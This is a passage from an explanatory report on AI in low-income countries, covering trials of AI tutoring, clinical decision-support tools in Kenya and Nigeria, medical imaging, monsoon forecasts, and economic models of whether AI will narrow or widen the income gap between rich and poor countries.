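The African results are also among the best so far. Across six studies in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States, the average gain was 0.12 standard deviations, and the World Bank warns that even this may be too high, because the studies are few and most were small pilots. In Türkiye, an upper-middle-income country, pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. When the researchers took it away, these pupils did worse than those who had never had one, apparently because they had relied on it for answers. A version designed to give hints instead largely avoided the problem.

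AI can also help pupils by saving teachers time. In Brazil, another upper-middle-income country, teachers used software to grade essays and spent more time discussing writing with their classes. Their pupils did better on the essay section of a university entrance exam.

### A safety net for clinics in Nairobi

The largest trials of a medical chatbot took place at Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. Whenever the officer finishes a part of a patient's notes, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns one of three signals. Green means no concerns, yellow gives advice the officer can ignore, and red shows a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to follow.

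*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without the tool. A panel of doctors read the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which officers had used AI. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had used it. Much of the benefit appeared only after Penda started coaching staff and showing them how often they ignored red warnings.

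OpenAI paid for the study, and its authors included several OpenAI employees as well as Penda staff. The doctors on the panel often disagreed with one another about what counted as an error. They also saw only the notes, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

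A stricter test followed within days. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

The raw figures make AI look slightly worse, but the two groups of patients were spread differently across clinics. One clinic accounted for 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI cut the odds of failure by 23%, though the result was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

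When 98% of patients recover anyway, even a useful tool can prevent few failures. The researchers considered extending the trial, but simulations suggested that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as deaths. The tool may still matter a great deal in individual cases. One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have missed, who turned out to need treatment and perhaps surgery.

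As in the first study, the notes improved. Reviewers were more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used AI. They also judged 1,000 of the red warnings, and found 92% to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But officers followed the advice completely in only about a fifth of these cases. The reviewers thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

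AI Consult cost an average of four cents per patient to run, not including the costs of building the software and training people to use it. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

### A second opinion in Kano

Reading notes is a cheap way to judge care, but an experiment in Nigeria suggests that it can flatter AI. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked with two private clinics in the city of Kano. For each of 660 visits:

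1. A community health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan of tests and treatment.
2. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient afresh and provided the actual care.
4. The physician then compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which one came after the AI's comments.

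The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and nearly always said the AI had helped. The physicians saw little or no improvement. They judged that 38% of the original plans left out a medicine the patient needed, and the AI's advice lowered that share by only 2.5 percentage points. The advice did not change how often the diagnosis was wrong.

University doctors then read the notes for 59 of the patients and judged that the AI's advice had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met these patients put the reduction at under four points, which could be due to chance. Most of the disagreement was over patients with high blood pressure, where the university doctors valued the AI's suggestions more. The university doctors may have been better judges because they had more training, but they could not know what the health worker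 had failed to write down.

The AI was at the same disadvantage because it relied on the health worker's description of the patient. When the researchers gave it the physician's description instead, its advice about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. The health workers followed about a third of the AI's suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

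### Text messages, X-rays and eye scans

PROMPTS is a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health. It sends advice suited to the stage of pregnancy, and women can text back questions. AI helps sort the questions so that staff can deal with the most urgent first. Rajet Vatsa and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for Jacaranda, ran a trial across 40 health facilities with about 6,000 women. Women with access to the service knew more and were better prepared for the birth, but the effects were small. Because the trial tested the whole service, it doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

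AI that reads medical images has a longer record, and some of it comes from low-income countries. These countries have fewer than 1,000 radiologists in total, about one for every million people, according to the World Bank. In Malawi, Peter MacPherson and colleagues (2021) tested software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Among adults with a cough who turned out to need tuberculosis drugs, the median wait for treatment was one day for those given the X-ray screening and an HIV test, compared with 11 days for those given normal care.

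In Rwanda, patients with diabetes had their retinas photographed to check for damage that can cause blindness. Some got a result from AI immediately, while others waited for a person to grade the images. Patients who needed a specialist were 30% more likely to go to one if they got the AI result. Its speed may have mattered as much as its accuracy, since patients are harder to reach once they have gone home.

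Whether such software is worth the money depends on what it replaces. The World Bank cites an Indian government assessment that found AI was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists at screening X-rays for tuberculosis at clinics in Maharashtra. At temporary lung clinics in Nigeria, where the alternative was to ask people about their symptoms, screening with portable X-ray machines and AI found only eight more cases and cost considerably more.

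### When the patients differ from the training data

A model learns from particular patients, machines and medical practices, and its accuracy can fall when any of these changes. The newsletter Under Development describes two examples from Africa.

An app for diagnosing skin conditions did much worse in Uganda, a low-income country, than in its developers' tests. The developers had reported an accuracy of about 70%, mostly on light skin. When Louis Kamulegeya and colleagues tried the app on 123 photographs from a Ugandan telehealth company, the correct diagnosis was among its top five suggestions for only 21 (17%). It identified none of the fungal infections, which were the most common problem in the sample. Redness that stands out on pale skin can look purple or brown on dark skin, so a model trained on few such images may miss it. Skin colour may explain only part of the drop, because the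 photographs may also have been poorer than those the developers used, and developers' tests on their own data tend to overstate accuracy.

The other example is tuberculosis software that flagged only about 25% of abnormal X-rays in a South African screening study. This appears to be the rural mobile health programme that Jana Fehr and colleagues described in 2021. South Africa is an upper-middle-income country. The software scores each X-ray from 0 to 100, and the clinic decides what score is high enough to send someone for a sputum test. A threshold that works for coughing patients in a hospital can be far too high in a village, where many people with tuberculosis have no symptoms yet and only faint signs on an X-ray.

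When Fehr's team set the threshold low, the software found as many of the confirmed tuberculosis cases as a radiologist did, but with more false alarms. A newer version matched the radiologist on both measures. In this case, testing the software locally and changing the threshold fixed much of the problem without the need to train a new model.

The World Bank gives the example of an AI system that ordered too many tests for Nigerian patients because it had learned the habits of richer countries. The example most likely comes from an early pilot of the Kano experiment, which Grady McPeak and colleagues reported in 2024. Before the main experiment, the researchers rewrote the AI's instructions to discourage unnecessary tests.

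The new instructions only partly worked. The AI's advice raised the share of patients whom health workers would test for a urinary infection from 7.6% to 11.6%, and for anaemia from 9.1% to 14.5%. The physicians tested about 4% of patients for each condition. Of the 42 additional tests that Abaluck and colleagues could check, only two were positive. The tests for urinary infection cost about 50 cents each, so they might be worthwhile even if few are positive.

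The AI's advice helped a little with malaria testing. The experiment took place in the dry season, when few people have the disease, yet without AI, health workers wanted to test 54% of patients for it. With AI, they wanted to test 50%, while the physicians tested only 24%.

Some diseases are so rare in rich countries that AI models have little data on them. *Under Development* reports that models from 2025 scored under 20% on West African cases of Buruli ulcer, yaws and leprosy. Poor recordings can also be a problem. In a Rwandan study of whether AI could decide which patients to refer by listening to their consultations, nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete, not counting any language errors.

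### Why a right answer may change nothing

A correct diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it and the patient can get treatment. In simplified form,

share of patients helped = share diagnosed correctly × share of diagnoses acted on × share who can get the treatment

Suppose an AI tool is right 90% of the time, the clinician acts on half of its correct answers, and 40% of patients can get the drug. Then 18% of patients benefit. A perfect tool would raise that to only 20%, while doubling the supply of the drug would raise it to 36%. The real figures vary by disease, but the example shows why a better model may make little difference where other resources are scarce.

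Breast cancer is an extreme case. About 90% of patients in the United States survive at least five years, compared with 40% in South Africa. According to *Under Development*, AI that spots tumours probably wouldn't do much to close the gap where chemotherapy is unaffordable and radiotherapy machines are rare. This may be too pessimistic, since tumours found early often need less treatment, but most patients would still need surgery.

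Patients' wishes matter too. In the first Penda study, patients who got only appropriate medicines were more likely to seek care elsewhere than those who got inappropriate ones (12.3% versus 7.9%). Some of them had presumably wanted an antibiotic they didn't need. If a clinician decides against prescribing one because of an AI tool's advice, the patient may go to another shop for it.

Farm advice can fail in a similar way. Programmes that send experts to farmers have often taught them something and sometimes changed how they farm, but the effects on harvests and profits have been inconsistent. A farmer who learns that her maize needs fertiliser may have no credit to buy it. If she gets a bigger harvest, she still needs a buyer who will pay enough to cover the cost.

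### Monsoon forecasts in Telangana

Weather forecasts avoid some of these problems because they help farmers with decisions they already have to make. Fiona Burlig and colleagues ran a trial in 250 villages in Telangana, a state in India, which is a lower-middle-income country. Farmers in some of the villages learned weeks in advance when the monsoon was likely to arrive. Those who had expected it sooner than forecast planted less land, which saved them from spending money on crops that would probably do badly. The World Bank reports that the forecasts' benefits were more than half as large as those of large irrigation schemes.

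The trial is evidence for the value of good forecasts, though the Bank presents it as evidence for AI. Its forecasts came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, which used a statistical method rather than one of the new AI weather models. AI matters because it makes forecasts cheaper. Training a weather model takes a lot of computing, but a weather service may be able to run the finished model on a laptop. Google already gives 80 countries free flood forecasts, including for rivers without long measurement records.

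For farmers in low-income countries, the forecast still has to be accurate for their district and reach them in a language they understand. A farmer with no savings may also be unable to profit from good news, such as early rains, because she cannot afford more seed.

### How good is the evidence?

Trials like these are rare. A 2026 study by Sautmann and Weinert, which the World Bank cites, used GPT-5 to help screen more than 280,000 papers and found 9,762 on AI in health care. Only 57 of them tested a tool for frontline health workers with real patients and staff in a poor setting. Just 17 of those, or 0.2% of the 9,762, measured the tool's causal effect on patients' health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care. The 17 exclude trials in rich settings, such as a well-funded London hospital, and trials of software that only specialists use, so other tools may have been tested too.

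The studies of chatbots and tutors are mostly short, and few of the researchers were entirely independent of the product. All six studies in the table took place in lower-middle-income countries.

| Study | Country | When researchers measured results | Who did the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business assistant | Kenya | Over 5 months | University researchers |
| Rori | Ghana | After about 8 months | Included staff of Rori's developer |
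| After-school English | Nigeria | After 6 weeks | World Bank staff, who helped to set it up |
| AI Consult, first study | Kenya | Up to 8 days after the visit | Penda and OpenAI staff |
| AI Consult, later trial | Kenya | Up to 14 days after the visit | Mostly outside researchers, with some Penda staff |
| Second opinion in Kano | Nigeria | Within a day or two of the visit | University and World Bank researchers, with one from the clinics |

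A two-week follow-up is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but not whether better blood pressure control prevents a stroke. Any gain from six weeks of tutoring may also fade by the next year.

A study with ties to the developer can still be right, and such studies don't always favour the product. Penda staff co-wrote both Kenyan studies, including the one that found no clear benefit to patients. But developers tend to test their products in places where they expect them to work. Penda already had electronic records, regular audits and a good internet connection. A rural clinic in Malawi with paper records might have more errors for AI to catch, but it would first need to buy computers.

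The trials also used old models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well behind even the cheap models of late 2026, so a new trial might find larger effects, especially from tutoring, where the model does most of the teaching. Better models would probably help less at Penda, where clinical officers often failed to act on good advice. A newer model in Kano would still depend on what the health worker had asked the patient and written down.

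Low-income countries should therefore be cautious about expecting the same results as Nairobi or Kano, but they don't need a trial of 100,000 patients before trying a tool. A ministry could introduce one in half of its clinics, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest on how many patients get the right drug and how many return still ill. At four cents a patient, running a tool like AI Consult for 100,000 visits would cost about $4,000, though following up the patients would cost far more.

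## Would wide use of AI narrow the income gap between countries?

Wide use of AI would probably not narrow the income gap between countries, at least in relative terms. Most economic models predict that AI will raise incomes in poor countries but raise them more in rich ones, which use it more and have more office work for it to speed up. Some models also show how a country that relies on selling cheap labour could end up poorer than before. Much depends on how widely poor countries use AI and on whether it helps workers or replaces them.

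### A simple formula for the gain

Economists often estimate AI's effect on a whole economy from what it saves on individual tasks:

productivity gain ≈ share of output in tasks AI can help with × share of those tasks where it is used × average cost saving

Suppose a tenth of a country's output comes from paperwork, firms use AI for half of that paperwork, and AI cuts the cost of that half by a fifth. The country can then produce about 1% more with the same people and machines.

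*The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), compares two well-known ten-year estimates for rich economies. Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks, that using it will be profitable in 23% of those, and that it will save 27% of the labour cost. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume 60%, 50% and 40%. Multiplying each set of figures gives gains of 1.2% and 12%, but the published estimates are 0.7% and 6.8%. The likely reason is that labour makes up only about 57% of total costs, so saving 40% of the labour cost cuts the total by 22.8%.

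The same paper estimates that 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries are highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do or help with much of the work. Nobody knows how much low-income countries will use AI over the next decade, so the 10% in the table is an assumption. The other figures for the rich economy come from Aghion and Bunel.

| Economy | Tasks AI can help with | Share where it is used | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
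|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 60% | 50% | 22.8% | 6.8% |
| Low-income | 26% | 10% | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| Low-income, with the rich country's mix of jobs | 60% | 10% | 22.8% | 1.4% |
| Low-income, with the rich country's adoption | 26% | 50% | 22.8% | 3.0% |

The low-income economy gains most from wider use of AI. Better AI alone would add less, because at 10% adoption even a model that did the work for free would add only 2.6%. Using Acemoglu's method, the World Bank likewise attributes two-thirds of the difference in gains between high-income and other countries to the other countries' lower adoption, and one-third to their lower exposure.

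The 26% is probably too low for this purpose, because it is a share of jobs, and office jobs usually produce more than farm jobs. In Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, finance, information technology and professional services accounted for 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

Acemoglu's estimate also looks low now. A study cited by the World Bank found that AI had already made American labour productivity 2.2% higher in 2026 than forecasters had expected in January 2020. That is three times the gain Acemoglu expected in ten years, though he used a different measure of productivity. If AI is more powerful than the early estimates assumed, everyone gains more, and the gap between heavy and light users grows.

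### Slower catching up

Poor countries can catch up only if their incomes per person grow faster than those of rich countries. The World Bank projects that without AI, advanced economies could grow by 1.2% a year in the 2020s and emerging and developing economies by 4.1%. In its most optimistic AI scenario, the figures are 3.6% and 4.9%. Emerging and developing economies still grow faster, but by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.9.

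These figures are for total output. Populations grow faster in poor countries, so the same growth in total output raises output per person by less. The next table subtracts rough population growth rates of 0.3%, 1% and 2.5% a year. It assumes that the low-income country's total output grows at the average rate for emerging and developing economies.

| Growth in output per person | Without AI | Most optimistic AI scenario |
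|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Emerging and developing economies | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Low-income country | 1.6% | 2.4% |

At these rates, emerging economies as a group would take about 120 years to halve the ratio between rich countries' incomes and their own, compared with about 32 years without AI. The low-income country would start to fall behind instead of catching up, even though AI had made it grow faster. In the World Bank's least optimistic scenario, AI raises growth in advanced economies only to 1.3%, so AI would hardly affect the gap.

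The World Bank bases these projections on current adoption rates, which could rise quickly. In its main scenario, adoption in low- and middle-income countries grows more than tenfold over a decade, but the adoption gap with high-income countries still widens from 24 to 46 percentage points. Anthropic (2025) similarly warned, based on its own usage data, that AI could reverse the recent convergence in incomes.

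Cerutti and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which regions trade with and lend to one another. Each region's productivity boost is proportional to its exposure to AI multiplied by its preparedness, which an IMF index measures. A country with half the American score on both would get a quarter of the American boost. Firms in the model respond by investing more, which raises output further.

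In the study's more optimistic scenario, output after ten years is 5.4% higher in the United States than it would have been without AI, 3.5% higher in China and 2.7% higher in a group labelled "low-income countries". In the cautious scenario, the gains are 1.8%, 1.2% and 0.9%. However, none of the eight countries in that group, which include Nigeria, Bangladesh and Senegal, is on the World Bank's low-income list. Malawi and Rwanda are in a "rest of the world" group, which gains 2.2% in the optimistic scenario and 0.7% in the cautious one. Since this group also includes rich countries such as the United Arab Emirates, its average is only a rough guide to what Malawi would gain.

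Cerutti and colleagues also tested a scenario in which export controls or shortages halved the productivity boost from AI in emerging and low-income countries, except China. Those countries' output gains fell by about one percentage point on average. Raising every country's preparedness to that of the best in its group helped, but rich countries still gained more.

### When AI replaces cheap labour

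So far AI has only raised productivity. A country can do worse if AI replaces the workers whose low wages attract its customers.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (Alonso, Kothari and Rehman, 2020) models a rich country and a developing one. Both produce goods with labour, ordinary capital and "robots", which stand for all the new technologies. The main assumption is that robots can replace workers. In the model, AI makes the robots more productive, which widens the income gap in three ways.

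The rich country gains more because it uses more robots. Suppose a robot does one worker's job for $30 a day. A firm saves money by using it where workers earn $150 a day, but not where they earn $3. If AI halves the robot's cost to $15, the firm in the rich country saves even more, but in the poor country the robot still costs more than a worker.

Investors also send money to the rich country, because robots become so profitable there, instead of building factories in the developing one. As a result, output in the developing country falls for a while.

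Finally, the developing country's exports may lose value. If robots replace unskilled workers but make skilled ones more productive, goods that require a lot of unskilled labour get cheaper. A country that specialises in such goods then earns less for the same work, and its output could fall permanently.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how a technology can make the world richer and a low-wage exporter poorer. World output is

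Y = Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers receive the rest, so the wage is (1 − α) × Y ÷ L. The developing country owns no capital and lives entirely on what its workers earn by producing for export. Automation raises α, because machines take over some of the tasks.

Suppose there are two units of capital per worker, and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. World output per worker rises by about 7%, from 1.32 to 1.41. But workers' share falls from 60% to 50%, so the wage drops by about 11%, from 0.79 to 0.71, and the developing country's income falls by the same percentage. If capital were plentiful enough, the rise in output would outweigh the smaller share, and wages would go up.

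In the long run, high returns encourage people to invest more, which makes labour scarcer relative to capital and pushes wages back up. In the simplest version of the model, workers end up better off than before. But if production also needs land or minerals, whose supply is fixed, the owners of those resources may take all the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz also point out that some technologies increase the demand for labour, as an AI tool might if it helped people do work they couldn't do before.

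This describes low-income countries that export garments better than those that export coffee or minerals. The World Bank expects AI to bring only small productivity gains in countries such as low-income Ethiopia, where most people farm, and to have little effect on jobs linked to exports.

That could change if better robots extend AI to manual work. In a moderate scenario, the World Bank expects AI to be able to do or help with 25% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries by 2035. If AI can also do routine physical work, the share exceeds 50%.

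Under the task formula, a low-income country whose exposure doubled would gain twice as much, so this should help. But an Ethiopian factory that pays workers a few dollars a day has little reason to buy robots, while a clothing company in Europe might use them to move its sewing back to Europe. Ethiopia could therefore lose jobs to robots without using any. European shoppers would get cheaper clothes, and so would Ethiopians if they could still afford to import them.

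### Call centres and outsourced office work

AI could undercut low wages soonest in office work for foreign customers. The Philippines, a middle-income country, has about 1.3 million people in call centres and other outsourced services. In one trial that the World Bank cites, an AI assistant raised the output of customer support staff by 15%. If output per worker rose that much across the Philippine industry, companies could handle the same work with about 170,000 fewer people. They would need as many people as before only if lower prices brought in 15% more work.

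AI has already had some effect on hiring in South Asia. After the release of ChatGPT, monthly job listings there fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that AI could most easily replace, according to the World Bank. Hiring slowed more at firms with links to foreign companies than at purely local ones. But a study of job advertisements in 84 economies found a clear fall only in high-income countries. Studies of outsourcing also disagree. One found that AI increased it, another found no measurable effect, and a third found that AI reduced outsourcing through online platforms.

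AI can also create work of this kind. Good machine translation might let a French-speaking accountant in Burundi work for clients in London, though those clients might use AI to do the accounting instead.

Low-income countries have few such jobs now, but they may lose the chance to create more. Selling services abroad has been one of the few ways for countries with little industry to earn foreign currency, and it requires less heavy infrastructure than manufacturing.

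People who lose office jobs in poor countries rarely stay unemployed, because few can afford to. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models an economy where about half the workers have informal jobs, such as street trading, which act as a buffer when AI changes the demand for formal ones. The model uses Latin American figures, and informal work is even more common in low-income countries. The unemployment rate may therefore hardly rise even if many people earn less.

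AI can also affect a country through the money that relatives working abroad send home. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimated AI exposure in 141 countries. Tajikistan, a middle-income country, has below-average exposure at home, but money sent from Russia equals 37% of its output. Tajikistan's exposure is above average when the jobs in Russia that earn this money are included.

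### Deena Mousa's case

In June 2026, Deena Mousa argued in the newsletter *Under Development* that AI will do less for poor countries than phones and mobile money did. She expects poor countries to gain from AI, but much less than rich countries.

She starts with what low-income countries lack to make good use of AI, stressing organisation as well as power and phones. In an experiment with Indian textile firms, free hands-on consulting raised productivity by 17%, but slowly. Most of the firms had never adopted the same methods before, although anyone could read about them. Even if a chatbot gives the advice, somebody still has to reorganise the factory.

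Mousa disputes the argument that a sufficiently useful technology draws investment in whatever it needs. She says electricity has been useful for 140 years, yet about 600 million Africans still don't have it. She adds that shortages come several at a time, so fixing one brings little return. Suppose a clinic has power, an internet connection and a trained nurse each half the time, independently of one another. It can use an AI tool that needs all three 12.5% of the time. An investor who pays for constant power raises that only to 25%.

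Mobile money is evidence for the opposite view. Shopkeepers put up their own money to become M-Pesa agents, and Cerutti and colleagues credit the service with improving Kenya's network coverage and internet access. But agents invested little and soon earned commission, whereas a rural power line costs far more and takes many years to pay for itself. AI is therefore more likely to attract investment in phones, chargers and local software than in the grid.

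Of the things a country needs to benefit from AI, skills may take the longest to build. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, are especially concerned about countries whose education and skills fall below a certain threshold. They want governments to monitor whether AI mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms or lowers the cost of adopting new technology more broadly. Lower adoption costs would do more to help the poorest countries catch up.

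Mousa also argues that poor countries have little office work for AI to improve. About 57% of workers in low-income countries are in farming, compared with 3% in high-income ones. She argues that AI raises productivity by changing how people work, so even if having little office work protects these countries from losing jobs to AI, it also keeps them from sharing in the productivity boom.

The best answer to her is the World Bank's argument that AI adds most where experts are scarcest. It can let less-trained people do parts of an expert's job, as when a nurse screens X-rays, and it sometimes helps weaker workers most. In one study, AI navigation narrowed the productivity gap between skilled and unskilled taxi drivers by 14%. (The struggling business owners in the Kenyan trial, by contrast, did worse with AI advice.)

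The task formula leaves out much of this benefit because it counts only work that people already do. If a district has no radiologist and spends nothing on reading scans, the formula assigns no value to AI reading them there. A low-income country could therefore gain considerably more than 0.6%.

Mousa accepts that the scarcity of experts affects people's welfare, but says that improving welfare is different from making a country prosperous. She also doubts that expertise is usually the main shortage. With AI, a midwife can use ultrasound to spot a dangerous pregnancy without a specialist, but the mother may still need a surgeon, blood and a hospital she can reach in time.

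This is a good objection to treating AI as a cure for poor health care, but it applies more in some cases than in others. In the Malawian tuberculosis trial, the drugs were available, but diagnosis delayed treatment. AI might also help remove some physical shortages by speeding up research. A country that can't use AI in its hospitals could still buy a cheaper drug that scientists elsewhere had used AI to find.

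If AI could soon do expert work with no expert involved, a poor country wouldn't need to train many experts. Mousa thinks this would make matters worse, because such AI wouldn't need local workers either, and the income would go to whoever owns the system.

### Who gets the profits?

Mousa regards ownership as the biggest problem. By her figures, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and own all fifty of the top-ranked models, so everyone else has to buy from them. Korinek and Stiglitz likewise expect AI to produce "superstar" firms in a few countries that serve the whole world. The IMF model by Cerutti and colleagues has no foreign ownership, so its results may be too favourable to poor countries.

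For simple uses, though, most of the benefit stays with the user. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, patients' savings on antibiotics were nearly four times the running cost of the AI tool. Even if that whole cost were profit for OpenAI, Kenyans would have come out ahead, not counting the costs of building the tool and training staff. Competition and open-weight models make it hard for any company to charge much more for this kind of work.

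The effect on a country's income is different when AI replaces workers. Suppose a bank in Kampala replaces a clerk who earns $300 a month with a foreign AI service that costs $50. Each month, the bank saves $250, the clerk loses $300, and $50 leaves Uganda. Uganda gains overall if the clerk finds other work worth more than $50 a month. But if the clerk was working from Kampala for a London bank that switches to the AI service, Uganda loses the whole $300 and the London bank gets the saving.

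There is some evidence that AI moves income from workers to owners. The World Bank cites a European study in which each doubling of a region's AI innovation cut workers' share of income by 0.2 to 0.53 percentage points, from an average of 52%. The French government can tax the owners who gain and help the workers who lose, but Malawi can't tax shareholders in California. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no system exists for taxing owners in one country to compensate workers in another. They propose international tax rules that would let governments tax digital companies' sales within their borders.

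### Better lives, higher incomes and catching up

AI could greatly improve people's lives in a poor country without making it much richer. If AI helps a clinical officer in Nairobi catch a child's illness she would otherwise have missed, the child and family benefit enormously, but the country's output that year hardly changes. Better schooling does raise incomes, but a ten-year-old who learns more arithmetic from an AI tutor won't start work for years. Growth figures for the next decade would therefore not reflect much of what AI did for health and education.

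A country can also gain from AI and still fall further behind. If AI adds 2.2% to an income of $1,000 a year, the gain is $22, while 5.4% added to $85,000, roughly output per person in the United States, is $4,590. Mousa, whose forecast is among the gloomier ones, doesn't claim that AI will make poor countries poorer in absolute terms. But Alonso and colleagues, and also Korinek and Stiglitz, show that this could happen to a country that depends on selling its labour, if AI replaces labour on a large scale. Korinek and Stiglitz find a similar danger for countries that depend on exporting natural resources, if AI reduces the world's need for those resources.

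For a family that can now afford another bag of maize, the $22 matters more than what Americans earn. But relative incomes also have practical effects. If pay in Britain rises much faster than pay in Malawi, more Malawian nurses will want to leave, and their clinics will have to offer more to keep them.
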